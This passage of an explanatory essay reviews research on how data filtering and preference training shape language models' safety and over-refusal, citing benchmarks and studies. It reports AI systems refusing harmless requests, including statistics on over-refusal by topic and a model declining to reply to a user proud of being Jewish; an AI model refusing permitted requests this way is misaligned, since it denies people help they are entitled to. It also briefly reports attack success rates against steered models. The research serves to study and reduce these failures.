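The model trained with toxic text was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every method. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did less damage to its general ability to predict text. Strong steering reduced its toxicity further but harmed its text prediction more than the clean model's. When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, steering became less effective again, although the steered models were still less toxic than the steered clean model.

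Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it disturbs those concepts too. In a very small artificial model, they found that this overlap shrank as a rare kind of data became more common. The theory would also explain why supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't target a particular direction, benefited so little.

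The researchers also tested attacks designed to make the steered models produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with toxic text and 46% against the one trained without it. With 200 prompts per model, that difference could be due to chance. None of the tests measured refusals, so they show that toxic text can help a model avoid toxicity but not that it reduces over-refusal.

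### Removing dangerous knowledge

The evidence for filtering is much stronger when the aim is to keep a model from learning specific dangerous facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. A keyword search cleared about 92% of the documents. The strictest filter removed all the others, while a milder one had a second model check some of them and restore those that seemed harmless.

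Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics without worsening their results on unrelated tests. The effect persisted through further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The main weakness was that the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reported a similar result for models trained on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not at predicting other proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models.

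O'Brien and colleagues suggest why these results differ from those on toxic text. Facts about a pathogen are precise and appear in few documents, so a model can't easily work them out from the remaining text. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from ordinary text. The researchers also tested models from the project behind *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which filtered out harmful content more generally. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The explanation fits these results, although the studies used different models and tests.

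*Safety Pretraining* also describes using a language model to rewrite harmful documents instead of deleting them. The rewritten versions explain why the original text is harmful and preserve historical and scientific information that a filter would remove. This resembles keeping a robot's failed actions in the data and labelling them as failures.

The type of text removed probably affects over-refusal more than the amount does. Technical details about a pathogen show little about how people balance helpfulness against harm, while arguments and insults show more, because other people's reactions often indicate where they thought a remark became offensive.

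### Keeping only safe answers over unsafe ones

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) filtered two widely used collections of preference pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the chosen answer is the safer of the two, even if both are harmful. In HH-RLHF, the researchers say, the chosen answer is the more helpful one. They had a language model classify every answer as safe or unsafe and kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. This left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8%).

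The percentages they published are enough to work out what the filter removed:

| Chosen answer / rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% | 12% |
| Unsafe / unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% | 41% |
| Safe / safe | 1.8% | 85.4% | 46% |
| Unsafe / safe | 0.3% | 1.8% | 1% |

Only about 0.3% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF have inverted safety labels, although Kumar and colleagues describe the dataset's labels as "effectively inverted". In most of the other pairs, both answers were harmful, and the label recorded which was less harmful. Those pairs are poor examples for a chatbot to copy, but they contain information about degrees of harm.

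The deleted pairs with two safe answers matter more for over-refusal. A needless refusal counts as safe, so the filter removed every pair in which a rater preferred a safe and useful answer to a needless refusal. Every rejected answer that remains is unsafe, so no remaining comparison teaches a chatbot that refuses every request that a refusal can be the worse answer. The scratched tables had the reverse problem, because deleting every trip with a scratch left no limit on how bad a scratch could be. The researchers don't report how many of the deleted pairs contained needless refusals, so the size of this loss is unknown.

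*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found almost no over-refusal on XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Across three models and two training methods, the average share of these prompts refused was between 0 and 1.6%, or at most about four prompts. This is good evidence that removing rejected refusals doesn't always make a chatbot too cautious.

But the experiment was a lenient test of that danger. The researchers started with versions of the models whose refusals had been removed, so they were initially inclined to help with almost any request. Some of the chosen answers may also have been helpful, since about a tenth of the training prompts were not clearly harmful. The researchers repeated the training on the ordinary versions, but for those they reported harmful answers and not over-refusal. They also didn't train any model on the unfiltered pairs, which would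 have shown what the filter changed.

Training on the filtered pairs made the models much safer. Before training, they gave harmful answers to about 85% of the prompts in three safety tests. Standard DPO lowered this to 23.5%, and a version that ordered the pairs from easy to hard lowered it to 9.9%. After standard DPO on a larger collection with noisier labels, one of the models still gave harmful answers 72% of the time, compared with 22% after training on the smaller set. Careful filtering therefore seems worthwhile even if some of the deleted pairs were useful.

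### Treating needless refusals as mistakes

Before developers had good ways to measure excessive refusal, they knew that chatbots could learn it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) explains that an earlier chatbot from the AI company Anthropic often avoided controversial questions because raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a reward model on preference pairs that include needless refusals as well as harmful answers. For each harmful prompt, the chosen answer is safe and the rejected answer is harmful. For each harmless prompt, the chosen answer is an ordinary safe reply, and the rejected answer is a refusal from a model that the developers instructed to refuse.

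In terms of the earlier formula, these pairs show that c is greater than zero. They don't show how large it is compared with k, because each prompt is either clearly harmful or clearly harmless. To estimate that, a learner would need borderline requests, such as a question about a medicine's lethal dose that could come from a worried parent or someone planning to hurt another person. Raters often disagree about such requests, so filtering for agreement would tend to remove them.

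The refusals are also artificial. Language models trained on artificial errors in Sudoku flagged most of those errors but few of the errors they made themselves. A reward model might similarly learn to penalise a blunt refusal but miss a vague answer that avoids the question. NVIDIA's main results don't include an over-refusal score, so they don't show how well the method worked.

### Measuring over-refusal

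In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmless and harmful prompts. The table shows their results for five of the models on the OR-Bench benchmark. The last column is Youden's J, which is 100% minus both error rates. It is zero for a model that refuses everything and also for one that gives a harmful answer whenever asked for one.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given unsafe answers | Youden's J |
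|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 70.0% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 47.6% |

Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost unrelated (correlation −0.03), so models that refused more harmless requests were not generally safer. Airavata made both mistakes often. Adjusting how readily it refuses would reduce one and increase the other, so it needs to get better at recognising harm.

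By contrast, *SSP-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, found that models with higher safety scores also refused more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99% on safety but answered only 78 to 84% of harmless borderline prompts. The results of the two studies may differ because the models in *SSP-Bench* recognised harm about equally well and differed mainly in how readily they refused, while those in the other study varied more in their ability to recognise it. The prompts also differed, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

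The choice of benchmark can change the conclusion about a single model too. *SSP-Bench* found a weak negative correlation between XSTest results and its own measure of over-refusal. A score near zero on XSTest, like those Kumar and colleagues found, therefore does not guarantee that a model will answer other harmless requests. Scientific requests may need separate tests. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares 19 leading models on prompts about biological research. It notes that developers compete to claim low rates of needless refusal but have no shared evidence to support those claims for scientific tasks.

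Over-refusal also varies by topic. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one example, a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, and the related model Llama-3-8B refused to respond because its answer might seem discriminatory. We would expect this pattern if toxicity filters had removed ordinary mentions of minorities, but refusal training focused on hate speech could also produce it.

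### Recovering from a harmful start

Refusals in training data typically begin in the first sentence. A model trained only on such examples gets no practice at stopping after it has begun a harmful answer, just as a car trained on careful driving gets little practice at returning to its lane. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. They also trained a model on examples in which a harmful opening turns into a refusal, which made it better at recovering.

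Kumar and colleagues tested recovery by supplying the first 20 tokens of a harmful reply and letting the model continue. After standard DPO, the three models produced harmful answers in 34 to 60% of cases. After training on the same pairs ordered from easy to hard, they did so in 15 to 29%. This suggests that a model can learn some recovery from ordinary examples, since the pairs were not designed to demonstrate it. Recovery data might reduce the remaining failures, but the experiment did not compare the two kinds of data.

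Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, applied the idea to models that reason before they answer. During reinforcement learning, they started some of the reasoning with a flawed argument and rewarded the model for reaching a good answer anyway. They used arguments for helping with harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones. The training made the models safer and also reduced over-refusal. Harmful openings alone would not have given the models practice at recovering from excessive caution.

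### Filtering or rewards?

The clearest evidence suggests that over-refusal comes from how developers train refusals. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares safety-training methods. One method, R2D, made models refuse many more harmful requests but often greatly increased their refusals of harmless ones. Another, SafeChain, reduced needless refusals but gave limited protection against harmful requests. Both methods started from the same models, so filtering of the pretraining text can't explain the difference.

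Al Hasan and Biswas also attribute over-refusal mainly to training after pretraining, because refusal rates were similar within a family of models and differed between families. This evidence is weaker, because models from one developer may share a pretraining filter as well as a method of teaching refusals, and the difference in over-refusal between families was not statistically significant.

In preference data, filtering and rewards overlap as causes of over-refusal, because filtering changes what the data rewards. If every pair with a rejected refusal is deleted, the remaining pairs can still favour refusing but can no longer penalise it. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that this is not enough to cause over-refusal in a model that starts out willing to help, but it could matter more for one that is already cautious.

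The evidence that pretraining filters cause over-refusal is indirect. Filters can weaken a model's ability to recognise toxicity, which could make it refuse harmless requests, but none of these experiments compared over-refusal with and without a filter. Researchers could pretrain one model with some toxic text and another without it, then make two copies of each and give them all the same refusal training, except that only one copy in each pair would see needless refusals among the rejected answers. Testing all four on closely matched harmful and harmless requests would show how much each choice affects over-refusal, and whether toxic text helps most with requests about the groups whose mentions filters tend to remove.
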